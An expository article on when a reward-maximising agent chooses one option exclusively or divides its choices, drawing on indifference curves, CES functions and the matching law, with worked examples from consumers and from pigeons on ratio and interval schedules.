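# Perfect and imperfect substitutes: when a reward-maximising agent chooses one option exclusively and when it divides its choices

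## What are substitutable outcomes, and what is exclusive or partial preference?

Two outcomes are substitutes when a person or an animal will accept one in place of the other. The chooser will exchange perfect substitutes at a fixed rate, however much of each they already have, but for imperfect substitutes the rate changes as they run low on one. This difference largely determines whether someone with two options puts all their time, money and effort into one or divides them between the two.

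A student has a free hour and two neighbours who pay for odd jobs in identical ten-euro notes. The first pays one note for every ten minutes of work, and the second pays one for every twenty. The student would earn six notes by spending the hour with the first neighbour, three by spending it with the second, and five by spending forty minutes with the first and twenty with the second. Any time spent with the second neighbour lowers the total, and already having five notes doesn't make the second neighbour's notes more attractive. If the neighbours swapped rates, the student would do best to work only for the second.

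A camper has to walk ten minutes to a hut for bread and an hour to a spring for water. The camper will still go to the spring, because after a few loaves and nothing to drink, a litre of water is worth more than any number of further loaves. If the spring were further away, the camper would use water more carefully, but bread still wouldn't replace it.

An agent is whoever does the choosing, such as a shopper or a pigeon. An option is something the agent can do, such as work for the first neighbour, walk to the spring or press a lever, and an outcome is what the agent gets by doing it. A reward-maximising agent makes the choices that yield the highest total value its circumstances allow, by its own measure of value. Because the measure is the agent's own, a student who enjoys the second neighbour's conversation gets more than a banknote from working there, and the two outcomes are no longer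 identical. An agent shows exclusive preference when it gives all its choices or time to one option over some period, and partial preference when it divides them between options.

### Rates of trade and the shapes they make

Economists describe how far one outcome can replace another using the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one outcome an agent would give up for a little more of the other. *Doing the best you can*, a unit of CORE Econ's open economics textbook, uses an imaginary worker named Karim, who cares about free time and spending money. With 15 hours of free time a day and €540 to spend, Karim would give up €94 for one more hour of free time. With 19 hours and €282, he would give up only €32. His marginal rate of substitution falls as he has more free time and less money.

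On a graph with free time on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis, an indifference curve joins all the combinations that Karim values equally. Its slope at any point, ignoring the minus sign, is the marginal rate of substitution there. Karim's curve bows towards the origin, so it is steep where he has little free time and flat where he has a lot. This shape indicates imperfect substitutes. Oregon State University's *Preference and Indifference Curves* attributes it to a preference for variety: someone who has only sandwiches to eat for a week would probably trade a lot of them for a few burritos.

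For perfect substitutes, the indifference curve is a straight line. In Macmillan's *Using Indifference Curves*, a woman likes peanut butter cookies and chocolate chip cookies equally well, so any mixture of ten cookies is as good to her as any other. She will swap one for one whether she has nine of a kind or only one. The rate must be fixed, but it need not be one for one. In Macmillan's *The Curvature of Indifference Curves*, a shopper cares only about the total quantity of tortilla chips and will always trade one 12-ounce bag for four 3-ounce bags. She much prefers a large bag to a small one, but the two are still perfect substitutes because the rate never changes.

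The third shape is a right angle, which represents perfect complements, goods the agent uses in fixed proportions. Someone with two left shoes and two right shoes gains nothing from more right shoes without more left shoes to match. The curve therefore runs horizontally and vertically from the corner where every shoe is paired. People also want ordinary complements together, but in less rigid proportions. Easier access to one raises consumption of the other, as cheaper cream raises the demand for coffee.

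Most pairs of rewards fall between the straight line and the right angle. Green and Freed (1993), in *The Substitutability of Reinforcers*, describe a continuum from highly substitutable rewards to complements. They put independent rewards in the middle, where consuming one does not affect consumption of the other. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* gives toothpaste and socks as an example of independent rewards.

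How substitutable two things are depends on the agent and on what the agent already has, so a pair has no fixed place on that continuum. The Macmillan chapter on curvature gives the example of a consumer choosing between bananas and strawberries. When she is so badly off that she is only trying to get enough calories, either fruit will do and her indifference curve is nearly straight. Once she has plenty to eat, she starts to care about variety and the curve bends sharply.

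### What the agent can get, and how the options pay

Indifference curves describe an agent's preferences, while the feasible set contains all the combinations of outcomes that its money, time or effort can obtain. In CORE Econ's example, Karim earns €30 an hour, so 12 hours of free time with €360 is in his feasible set, but 12 hours with €450 is not. Because each hour off costs him the same €30, the outer edge of the set is a straight line. The edge is curved for the textbook's short-story writer, who tires as the day goes on and whose effective hourly earnings fall from about $43 after two hours of work to about $19 after eight.

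A maximiser picks the point in the feasible set that lies on its highest indifference curve. Whether that point is a single outcome or a mixture depends on the shapes of both its indifference curves and the boundary of the feasible set.

In the laboratory, experimenters set that edge by choosing a schedule, the rule that decides when an action is rewarded. For example, a pigeon may face two keys, small discs on a wall that it can peck for grain. A ratio schedule rewards the pigeon after a number of pecks, which is either the same every time (a fixed ratio) or varies around an average (a variable ratio). Twice the pecks therefore bring twice the grain. An interval schedule rewards the first peck after some time has passed, and that time may also be fixed or variable. Extra pecking soon adds little grain, because it doesn't shorten the wait.

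Baum (2016), in *Driven by Consequences*, puts the two variable schedules into simple formulas. Let *B* stand for the amount of an activity and *r* for the rate at which it pays. On a variable-ratio schedule

*r* = *B* / *v*,

where *v* is the average amount of the activity that one payoff requires. The graph is a straight line with no ceiling. On a variable-interval schedule, approximately,

*r* = 1 / (*t* + *a*/*B*),

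where *t* is the average wait before a payoff becomes available and *a* is a constant that reflects how long the animal's bouts of the activity last. As *B* grows, the term *a*/*B* shrinks towards nothing and *r* levels off at 1/*t*. If the average wait is one minute, the pigeon can collect about sixty payoffs an hour and no more, however furiously it pecks.

An animal can have good reason to divide its choices even when the two outcomes are perfect substitutes. If two keys deliver the same grain on interval schedules, the clock behind the right key keeps running while a pigeon works at the left one. Grain becomes more likely to be waiting at the right key, so the pigeon gains by visiting it occasionally. On two ratio schedules, a neglected key gets no better with time, so this reason to switch disappears. Baum argues that switching would then depend on outcomes that cannot fully replace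 each other. An observer who sees an animal dividing its time therefore cannot infer that it wants two different things without also knowing how each option delivers its rewards.

### Partial preference and two things it resembles

Philosophers and decision theorists use "preference" to mean that an agent values one option above another. In studies of animal choice, the word usually means the observed share of pecks or minutes that each option receives. "Partial preference" belongs to the second usage and can be confused with "incomplete preferences", which belongs to the first.

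An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two things, it ranks one above the other or values them equally. They are incomplete if, for some pair, it does neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that reflection or better information would close in exactly one way, gaps that the agent could close in several ways, and gaps that it cannot close at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

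The camper has no such gap, and can say of any two bundles of bread and water whether one is better or they are equally good. This complete ranking is why the camper goes to both the hut and the spring. Conversely, someone who can't rank two careers may drift into one and spend forty years in it, showing exclusive preference in behaviour despite an incomplete ranking. Indifference also differs from an incomplete ranking, since the woman with the cookies has ranked a peanut butter cookie and a chocolate chip cookie as equal.

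Partial preference is a pattern over time. At any given moment every choice looks exclusive, because a pigeon pecks one key at a time and the student is at one neighbour's house or the other's. Baum therefore treats choice as an allocation of time among activities. The period of measurement can affect whether preference appears exclusive or partial. In one of Baum's examples, a forager short of calcium switches to a rare calcium-rich prey and for a time may take nothing else. An observer who watched only that episode would record exclusive preference, but would record partial preference after staying long enough to see the animal return to its usual food. The period doesn't always matter. Baum notes that for a pigeon with two variable-interval keys, twenty minutes and three hours give the same result, apart from more noise in the shorter sample.

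### Where the claim comes from

Early economists mostly assumed that people pursue pleasure and that differences in its amount drive their decisions. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure these amounts accurately, and argued that social scientists should use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford entry, economists have largely not adopted this definition. It has an obvious appeal for anyone who studies animals, though, because a rat's choices are most of the evidence an experimenter has.

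Psychologists had meanwhile been studying something similar under other names. Hursh and Roma (2016), in *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice*, point out that economists' goods are what behaviourists call reinforcers, things that strengthen the behaviour that produces them. Both disciplines study how a chooser divides limited resources among alternatives. Rachlin, Green and colleagues (1976), in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, applied budget lines, indifference curves and substitutability to experiments in which rats chose between two commodities and took more of whichever became cheaper. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, the same four researchers extended the economic theory of value to nonhuman consumers more generally. Hursh and Roma, however, prefer the analytical methods of economics to concepts they regard as hypothetical,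 such as indifference curves.

In a 2016 paper, Baum writes, "When consequences are perfectly substitutable, exclusive preference may occur". He adds that partial preferences may occur when consequences are imperfectly substitutable.

Perfect substitutes can lead to exclusive preference but do not guarantee it. As above, interval schedules can make it worthwhile to divide one's time between two sources of the same grain. A reward-maximiser may also divide its time when the options pay equally. If both neighbours paid the student a note every ten minutes, any division of the hour would bring in six notes. *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules* (Herrnstein and Loveland, 1975) makes the same point about pigeons. Maximising implies no particular split when the ratios are equal, but it implies exclusive preference for the smaller ratio when they are unequal. Imperfect substitutes,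 likewise, do not guarantee partial preference. A shopper who likes a little variety in breakfast cereal may still buy only one brand if the other costs five times as much, because the indifference curve is only slightly bowed and the price difference is large.

Baum derives exclusive preference from the matching law, without assuming that the animal maximises reward. The matching law is the finding that the ratio of behaviour between options follows the ratio of rewards obtained from them. When a pigeon pecks two keys for the same grain on unequal ratio schedules, its share of rewards from the richer key exceeds its share of pecks there as long as it pecks both keys. Shifting pecks to the richer key also shifts rewards, so the shares remain unequal until the pigeon stops pecking the poorer key. A maximiser would also choose only the richer key, so exclusive choice between perfect substitutes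 is not by itself evidence that an animal maximises anything.

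## When does a maximiser choose one option, and when does it mix?

We assume for now that the agent maximises reward and knows how each option is rewarded. Two perfect substitutes at fixed prices are the easiest case to work out, because the indifference curves and the edge of the feasible set are both straight lines.

### Perfect substitutes at fixed prices

Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of the two outcomes. Because the agent always trades them at the same rate, its value for any combination is

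*u* = *ax* + *by*,

where *a* is the value of one unit of the first outcome and *b* is the value of one unit of the second. Their prices are *p* and *q*. The prices could be in minutes or pecks, but euros are easier to follow. A euro spent on the first outcome buys 1/*p* units and adds *a*/*p* to the total, while a euro spent on the second adds *b*/*q*. Neither figure changes with what the agent already has. If *a*/*p* is larger, moving a euro from the second outcome to the first raises the total, and so does moving the next one, until there are no euros left to move. If the two figures are equal, moving money makes no difference and every division of the budget is equally good.

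The shopper who will always trade one large bag of tortilla chips for four small ones has *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. Suppose she has €88, a large bag costs €4 and a small one costs €1.10. She can buy 22 large bags, which are worth 88 small ones to her, or 80 small bags. Splitting the money equally gets her the equivalent of 84 small bags, so she should buy only large ones. If the price of a small bag drops to €0.88, she can buy 100 of them and should buy nothing else. She switches entirely from large bags to small ones once the small bags cost less than €1, even if the difference is only one cent, and whether she has €88 or €8,800.

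### The test for a corner

Economists call choosing only one outcome a corner solution, because it lies where the edge of the feasible set meets an axis. They call a mixture an interior solution. *Utility Maximization* (Autor, 2016) shows that at an interior solution, the next dollar adds the same value whichever good the consumer spends it on. In its example, a consumer has $12 to spend on two goods priced at $1 and $2, and her value from *x* units of the first and *y* units of the second is ¼ ln *x* + ¾ ln *y*. She buys 3 units of the first good and 4.5 of the second. One more dollar spent on either good would add about 0.083 to her value. If the two figures differed, she could do better by moving some money to the good with the higher one.

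At a corner, where the consumer buys only one of the goods, her marginal rate of substitution can differ from the price ratio even though she has nothing to gain by changing her purchases. She must give up *p*/*q* units of *y* for each unit of *x*. She spends everything on *x* if her marginal rate of substitution, measured here in units of *y* per unit of *x*, is at least *p*/*q* when she buys no *y*. If it is higher, she would give up more *y* at that price but has none left. Autor describes such a consumer as wanting a negative quantity of one good, and remarks that this must be true of many products that people don't buy.

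For perfect substitutes, the marginal rate of substitution is *a*/*b* everywhere, so the test reduces to comparing *a*/*p* with *b*/*q*. For any other pair the rate varies, so an agent that would trade one option for the other in the middle of its budget line may refuse to at the end.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the usual measure of where a pair of outcomes falls between perfect complements and perfect substitutes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of amounts chosen when the ratio of prices changes by one per cent. John Hicks designed it in 1932 to measure how easily a firm could replace one input, such as labour, with another. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, Abba Lerner quickly pointed out that it effectively measures the curvature of the curve joining combinations of inputs that yield the same output. This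 curve is the firm's equivalent of a consumer's indifference curve.

In general σ differs from one point on a curve to another. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function keeps it the same everywhere. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the function in a 1961 paper on labour and capital, whose history Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, has pieced together from archives. As a consumer's value function it is

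*u* = (*a* *x*^ρ + (1 − *a*) *y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on *x*, and ρ sets the curvature. When ρ = 1, the function is the straight-line case with *b* = 1 − *a*.

Bergstrom (2015) points out in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* that every function in the family is a weighted average, which makes ρ easier to picture. With equal weights, the function at ρ = 1 is the arithmetic mean, so a bundle with 8 units of *x* and 2 of *y* is as good as 5 units of each. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches the geometric mean, and the same bundle becomes only as good as 4 of each. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the function approaches the smaller of the two amounts, and the bundle becomes only as good as 2 of each.

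Rutherford (2002), in *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions*, gives the amounts of each good that a CES consumer buys. Dividing one by the other leaves

*x*/*y* = (*a* *q* / ((1 − *a*) *p*))^σ.

The ratio of *x* to *y* doesn't depend on the budget, so a richer CES consumer buys more of both goods in the same proportions. With equal weights, the ratio is (*q*/*p*)^σ. If *y* costs 25 per cent more than *x*, the consumer buys 1.25^σ units of *x* for each unit of *y*.

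| σ | ρ | Equal amounts as good as 8 of *x* and 2 of *y* | Units of *x* bought per unit of *y* | Share of *x* in units bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 2 of each | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 of each | 1.25 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.8 of each | 3.05 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 4.95 of each | 86.7 | 99% |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5 of each | buys no *y* | 100% |

At σ = 1 the agent spends half its money on each outcome, whatever the prices, and so gets a few more units of the cheaper one. At σ = 20 it buys about 87 units of *x* for each unit of *y*. An experimenter who watched fifty choices might well see no *y* and record an exclusive preference, although the two outcomes are not perfect substitutes. The third column helps to explain why the agent buys so little *y*. At σ = 20 the lopsided bundle is worth only one per cent less than an even one with the same number of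 units, so the benefit of variety is tiny compared with a 25 per cent difference in price.

However, choices between near-perfect substitutes don't look exclusive at every price. If *y* costs only one per cent more than *x*, an agent with σ = 20 takes 55 per cent of its units as *x* and 45 per cent as *y*. An agent that treated the two as perfect substitutes would take only *x*.

An exercise that Rutherford sets his students illustrates the lower values of σ. Mikki spends 60 per cent of her income on skiing, then moves to a town where skiing costs ten times as much and spends 30 per cent on it. If everything else she buys counts as one good, σ is about 1.54. She skis a twentieth as much as before, but she still divides her spending between skiing and other things.

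No CES consumer with a finite σ above zero ever gives up a good completely. As *y* runs out, the amount of *x* that a little more *y* is worth grows without limit, so the all-*x* corner fails the test at any price. This is a peculiarity of the formula, which can't describe the many people who have never bought a ski pass.

### Imperfect substitutes without mixing

A small change to the value function lets such people in. Suppose that

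*u* = ln(1 + *x*) + ln(1 + *y*),

with *x* costing €1 and *y* costing €5. These are imperfect substitutes, since each further unit of either outcome adds less than the one before. An agent with €3 nevertheless buys three units of *x* and no *y*. At that point another euro's worth of *x* would add value at a rate of 1/4, and a euro's worth of *y* at a rate of 1/5. In terms of the corner test, the marginal rate of substitution is 0.25 and the price ratio is 0.2.

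With €9 the same agent mixes. If it bought only *x*, its marginal rate of substitution would fall to 0.1, well below the price ratio. It does best with 6.5 units of *x* and 0.5 of *y*, for a value of about 2.42, compared with 2.30 for nine units of *x*. Below €4 the agent buys only *x*, and above €4 it spends half of every additional euro on *y*. Its tastes and the prices stay the same throughout, but an observer who knew only that it had started to mix could easily make the mistake of concluding that the two outcomes had become worse substitutes.

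The 1 inside each logarithm causes this. Without it, the marginal value of *y* would grow without limit as *y* ran out, as in the CES case, and the agent would always buy some. Bhat (2007), in *The Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Model*, studies a wider family of value functions that includes this one, and explains that the added constants make the indifference curves meet the axes at an angle instead of approaching them forever without touching. A curve that meets an axis has a finite slope there, so if the other good's price is low enough, the agent buys only that good.

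Bhat wanted such functions because households choose several things from a list without choosing all of them. A family may own a sedan and a minivan but no pick-up truck, or spend a weekend on two leisure activities out of a dozen. *Modeling consumer demand for variety* proposes a similar function for shoppers who buy more than one variety of a product but not every variety. According to the paper, standard demand models are limited because they allow only interior solutions. The paper's own model includes perfect substitutes as a special case.

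There is a second way for imperfect substitutes to produce exclusive choice. Some people would rather see the whole of one television serial than half of each of two. For them, having more of something makes a further unit of it more attractive. A simple formula for such preferences is

*u* = *x*² + *y*².

The indifference curves are arcs of circles that bulge away from the origin, so the rate of trade still varies with the amounts, and the outcomes are not perfect substitutes. On a straight budget line the agent always specialises. If *x* costs €1, *y* costs €1.25 and the budget is €10, the agent can buy ten units of *x*, worth 100, or eight units of *y*, worth 64. A mix of about 3.9 units of *x* and 4.9 of *y* is worth only 39, the lowest value it can get by spending the whole budget.

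At that worst bundle, the next euro adds equal value whichever good it is spent on, so equal marginal value is not enough to identify an optimum. Bergstrom notes that a CES function has the ordinary bowed-in indifference curves only if ρ is at most 1. This agent has ρ = 2, and the formula for *x*/*y* then gives the worst bundle.

The corner test only checks whether a small move away from the corner would help. For this agent both corners pass, although one is worth 100 and the other 64. On a straight budget line, a corner that passes is the best point if the indifference curves are straight or bow towards the origin. If they bow away from the origin, the agent has to compare the two corners directly. When prices are equal the corners tie, but every mixture is worse than either corner, whereas with straight indifference curves a tie makes every mixture just as good.

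Autor also mentions that corners can arise regardless of taste, because some goods come only in whole units. A couple who would love a week in Norway and a week in Portugal but can afford only one flight must choose one country this year, however much they like variety.

### Perfect substitutes with mixing

The analysis so far assumes that the feasible set has a straight edge, so each further unit of one good means giving up the same amount of the other. If an option yields less the more the agent uses it, the edge bows outwards, and even an agent with straight indifference curves may do best by mixing.

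A person has five hours to pick identical apples from two trees and wants as many as possible. Picking slows at each tree as the person moves from the low branches to the high ones. In *t* hours, the first tree yields 60√*t* apples and the second yields 30√*t*. Spending all five hours at the first tree yields about 134 apples, while spending four hours there and one at the second yields 120 + 30 = 150. By the end of the time at each tree, the person is picking 15 apples an hour, so moving a minute from one tree to the other would gain nothing.

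The picker visits the second tree only because picking from the first has become slow, not out of a taste for variety. An interval schedule in a laboratory changes a pigeon's feasible set in a similar way.

A maximiser may still choose one option exclusively when the edge of the feasible set is curved. After five hours the first tree still yields about 13.4 apples an hour, so the picker would never go to the second tree if it gave a steady 12. If it gave a steady 15, it would be worth moving after four hours. The general test compares the marginal rate of substitution with the slope of the feasible set's edge at the corner. When the edge is straight, that slope is the price ratio.

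Moving between options may also take time or effort. Suppose the trees in the original example stand an hour's walk apart. A picker who visits both has only four hours left for picking, and can pick at most about 134 apples, the same as by staying at the first tree. If the walk is any longer, staying is better. The feasible set is of a different kind here, because using the second option at all uses up a fixed amount of time. Fixed losses like this favour specialising, as does work that gets quicker with practice.

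The table covers the usual cases, in which the indifference curves are either straight or bowed towards the origin and the edge of the feasible set is either straight or bowed outwards.

| | Straight feasible set: each option pays at a fixed rate | Curved feasible set: each option pays less the more the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight value: perfect substitutes** | Exclusive, unless the options tie, when any division is equally good. Example: the tortilla chips. | Mixes, unless one option at its slowest still beats the other at its fastest. Example: the apple trees. |
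| **Curved value: imperfect substitutes** | Mixes, unless the marginal rate of substitution at a corner is on the favourable side of the price ratio. Example: the agent with €9, but not with €3. | Has two reasons to mix, a taste for variety and falling returns. A large enough difference between the options can still outweigh both. |

Mixing can be strictly better than choosing one option in every cell except the top-left. The table leaves out bulging indifference curves because the result depends on whether they curve more than the edge of the feasible set. If that edge were the quarter circle *x*² + *y*² = 100, the agent with *u* = *x*² + *y*² would value every point on it equally.

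### Why a maximiser gains nothing by tossing a coin

So far the agent could take some of each outcome. Suppose instead that a raffle winner must choose between a bicycle worth 10 to her and a guitar worth 6, and that she can't have both. She could let chance decide, taking the bicycle with probability π. If she judges gambles by their expected utility, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, this is worth

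10π + 6(1 − π) = 6 + 4π,

which is highest at π = 1. Probability has taken the place of the budget, and the calculation is the straight-line one again. Randomising can match the better prize if the two are equally good, but never beat it.

Even though a bicycle and a guitar are poor substitutes, a coin toss between them doesn't satisfy an agent's taste for variety, because she wants some of each and the toss gives her only one. For example, an agent with the value function ln(1 + *x*) + ln(1 + *y*) values 2 units of each outcome at 2.20, but 4 units of either one alone at 1.61. A coin toss between 4 units of *x* and 4 units of *y* is therefore also worth 1.61.

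*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) traces the general result to the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, the axiom requires that someone who prefers prize A to prize B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the consolation prize is the same. A mixture of two gambles therefore always lies between them in value. The result assumes that the prizes don't depend on how the agent decides. That assumption fails if, for example, a goalkeeper can predict a penalty-taker's choice, which gives the penalty-taker a good reason to be unpredictable.

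Repeating a choice makes partial preference possible, but doesn't by itself make it worthwhile. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between a unit of *x* and a unit of *y*. If the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, the total is the sum of the individual values, and the agent should take the better outcome every time. It has a reason to divide its choices only if value depends on what it accumulates, or if having had something recently makes it want that thing less.

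With the same logarithmic value function applied to the ten-choice totals, ten units of *x* are worth 2.40 and five of each are worth 3.58. Tossing a fair coin for each choice is worth 3.51 on average, because the coin sometimes gives an uneven split, such as seven of one and three of the other. The benefit comes from dividing the choices, and doing so at random slightly reduces it.

Tastes may also change between occasions. Bhat describes models by Igal Hendel and Jean-Pierre Dubé in which a shopper buys several varieties of a product on one trip because she expects to want different ones on different days. On any given day the varieties are perfect substitutes for her and she consumes only one, so her basket is mixed because it covers many of these exclusive choices.

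However, people also vary their choices where expected utility theory gives them no reason to. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times. In one treatment, they repeated a question several times in a row and told people beforehand. By Adeney's account, 71 per cent still chose different gambles when the repeats were consecutive, and 90 per cent did when they were spread out.

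One explanation is that people like to randomise. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2012) models an agent who randomises on purpose because it prefers the mixture to the other available gambles. Such an agent can't be an expected-utility maximiser. In a related theory that Adeney describes, the agent is unsure which of several value functions to use and judges each gamble by the lowest value any of them gives. Suppose gamble A is worth €10 and gamble B €2 under one function, and the reverse under another. Each gamble is then worth €2 in the worst case. A coin toss between them might be worth about €6 under either function, so the agent strictly prefers the toss.

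People may instead prefer one gamble but sometimes pick the other because they judge the gambles with some error. Adeney tested the two explanations on 900 people recruited online. They first chose how to mix two gambles, then how to mix one of those gambles with the mixture they had just made. Someone who wanted the first mixture should put all the weight on it the second time, while someone with a noisy preference for one gamble should keep favouring that gamble.

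About half of the mixtures that people specified in the first part put all the weight on a single gamble, as expected utility theory predicts. Among the rest, between 75 and 80 per cent of the answers fitted noisy preference, significantly more than random answering would produce, and fewer than 15 per cent fitted a real taste for mixing. The raw percentages somewhat overstate the support for the noise explanation, because it predicts only a lean in one direction, which is easier to satisfy than a prediction of nearly full weight on one option. But answers that fitted a taste for mixing were rarer than Adeney's comparisons with chance would suggest. He concludes that giving people the option they choose most often would probably serve them better than giving them a mixture in the proportions they chose.

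## What do animals choose when both options pay the same reward?

If two keys deliver the same grain, a pigeon has no reason to want some from each. Baum remarks that identical goods guarantee perfect substitutability, so an experimenter who uses the same food for both keys knows the indifference curves are straight without measuring them. The experimenter can then change only the schedules to find out how much a pigeon's choices depend on the way each key delivers the food.

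### Two ratio schedules

Herrnstein and Loveland gave pigeons two keys, each with its own variable-ratio schedule. *Choice Dynamics in Concurrent Ratio Schedules of Reinforcement* (Bell-Garrison, 2018) reports that the average requirement ranged from 11 to 100 pecks per payoff and was sometimes the same for both keys. A peck at one key never counted towards a payoff at the other.

When the two keys require different numbers of pecks per reward, the pigeon is in the same position as the student with two neighbours, and a maximiser would peck only the key that requires fewer.

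Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons came close to maximising reward. On unequal ratios they pecked almost exclusively at the key with the lower requirement, even when the difference was small. On equal ratios they showed no consistent preference, which also fits maximising. Bell-Garrison describes a similar result from 1971, when Richard Shull and Stanley Pliskoff set both requirements at 60. Their pigeons seldom switched but didn't consistently favour either schedule.

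Herrnstein and Loveland reported that their pigeons "usually, though not always" maximised payoffs per peck. The exceptions may have occurred because a pigeon has to learn which key is better from payoffs that arrive irregularly. If the keys require 30 and 35 pecks per payoff, a thousand pecks earn about 33 payoffs on the better key and 29 on the worse one, so a pigeon that splits its pecks evenly gets only 7 per cent less food than one that always chooses the better key. Mazur and Ratti (1991), in *Choice behavior in transition*, found that animals develop a preference faster when the ratio between the two reward probabilities is larger. They relate this to Weber's law, the principle that animals notice a difference more easily when it is larger relative to the quantities being compared. A pigeon may therefore divide its pecks between two ratio schedules early in training because it is still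 learning which one is better.

### How pecks turn into food

The experimenter sets the schedule, but the number of payoffs also depends on what the pigeon does. Prelec and Herrnstein (1978), in *Feedback functions for reinforcement*, call the formula that connects behaviour to payoffs a feedback function. Baum's two formulas in the opening section are feedback functions that give the rate of payoff as *r* = *B*/*v* on a variable-ratio schedule and, approximately, as *r* = 1/(*t* + *a*/*B*) on a variable-interval schedule.

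In the interval formula, the denominator is the average time between payoffs. The schedule takes *t* to make a payoff ready, and the pigeon then takes *a*/*B* to collect it, where *B* is the share of its time that the pigeon spends at the key. Let *a* be 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. A pigeon that never leaves the key takes six seconds on average to collect a payoff once it is ready. A pigeon that spends half its time there takes twelve seconds, and one that spends a tenth of its time there takes a minute.

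Prelec and Herrnstein use a version of the formula that counts pecks instead of time. It is exact if the waits follow an exponential distribution, the pigeon pecks at random moments and switching carries no penalty. Real pigeons peck in bouts, so the formula is approximate for them.

### Two interval schedules

Suppose that payoffs take an average of 1 minute to become ready at the left key and 3 minutes at the right. A pigeon that spends all its time at the left key collects 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 payoffs a minute. If it spends three-quarters of its time there and the rest at the right key, it collects

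1/(1 + 0.1/0.75) + 1/(3 + 0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.88 + 0.29 ≈ 1.18

payoffs a minute. By leaving the left key for a quarter of the time, the pigeon loses less than 0.03 payoffs a minute there, because the clock keeps running while it is away. It gains ten times as much at the right key.

The last column of the table gives the result for two ratio schedules, one requiring a minute of pecking per payoff and the other three minutes. Totals may differ slightly from the sum of the columns because of rounding.

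| Share of time at the richer key | Interval: payoffs a minute, richer key | Interval: payoffs a minute, poorer key | Interval: total | Ratio: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

On the ratio schedules, the pigeon loses two-thirds of a payoff for every minute it moves from the richer key to the poorer one. On the interval schedules, its total payoff rises as it starts to visit the poorer key, peaks at a 3 to 1 split and then falls.

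A little calculus shows why the peak is there. The gain from spending slightly more time at a key is the derivative of *r* with respect to *B*, which works out as

*a*(*r*/*B*)².

At the best split, this gain must be the same at both keys, as with the consumer's last dollar. Since *a* is the same for both, *r*/*B* must be too, so the pigeon earns as much per minute at one key as at the other. At the 3 to 1 split, 0.882/0.75 and 0.294/0.25 are both about 1.18. The pigeon therefore spends three times as long at the left key and collects three times as many payoffs there.

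The peak is also rather flat, so any split that gives the richer key between 50 and 90 per cent of the time earns within 3 per cent of the maximum. A pigeon that ignores the poorer key altogether loses much more. Spending just three minutes an hour there raises its total from 0.91 to about 1.10 payoffs a minute, nearly three-quarters of the possible gain.

In *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm to Study Neural Mechanisms*, rats poked their noses into a left or a right port on two interval schedules, and the reward always came from a third port between them. Although both options deliver the reward in the same place, a rat still collects the most rewards by visiting both side ports and going more often to the one that produces rewards more frequently.

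### The matching law

When the ratio of behaviour equals the ratio of rewards, as at the 3 to 1 split, an animal satisfies the matching law:

*B*₁/*B*₂ = *r*₁/*r*₂.

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates of reward that the animal actually obtains from the two options. Herrnstein discovered this relation with three hungry pigeons and two keys, red on the left and white on the right (*Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, 1961). Each reward was four seconds' access to grain. He used four pairs of variable-interval schedules. In the first three, the average waits on the two keys were 3 and 3 minutes, 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, and 1.8 and 9 minutes. In the fourth, one key had an average wait of 1.5 minutes and the other never gave a reward. Every pair offered about 40 rewards an hour in total, so only their division between the keys changed.

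Herrnstein left each pair of schedules in place for weeks and averaged the last five sessions. The share of a pigeon's pecks on a key was always within about 8 per cent of the share of payoffs it obtained there.

This result depended on a changeover delay, a period of 1.5 seconds after a pigeon switched keys during which no peck could earn food. In sessions without the delay, two pigeons that obtained about 66 per cent of their payoffs from one key gave it only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks. Herrnstein reasoned that, without the delay, the first peck after a switch sometimes brings food, which rewards the pigeon for switching. The birds then switch often, and their pecks are divided more evenly than their payoffs.

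Matching describes totals over thousands of pecks, but it can result from a simple short-term pattern. According to *The active time model of concurrent choice*, pigeons on two equal interval schedules mostly alternate between the keys. If one key gives rewards twice as often as the other, the most common sequence is two pecks at that key followed by one at the other.

In 1974 Baum proposed a more flexible form, the generalised matching law:

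log(*B*₁/*B*₂) = *s* log(*r*₁/*r*₂) + log *b*.

The generalised matching law can be written as *B*₁/*B*₂ = *b*(*r*₁/*r*₂)^*s*. The term *b* is bias, a constant preference for one option that doesn't depend on how often it is rewarded. For example, a pigeon might favour the left key because the right one is stiff. If *b* = 2, the ratio of left pecks to right pecks is twice what it would be without bias, so a pigeon that gets equal rewards from the two keys pecks the left one twice as often. The exponent *s* is sensitivity, which is how steeply the behaviour ratio *B*₁/*B*₂ changes with the reward ratio *r*₁/*r*₂. If both *s* and *b* equal 1, the formula becomes Herrnstein's original law.

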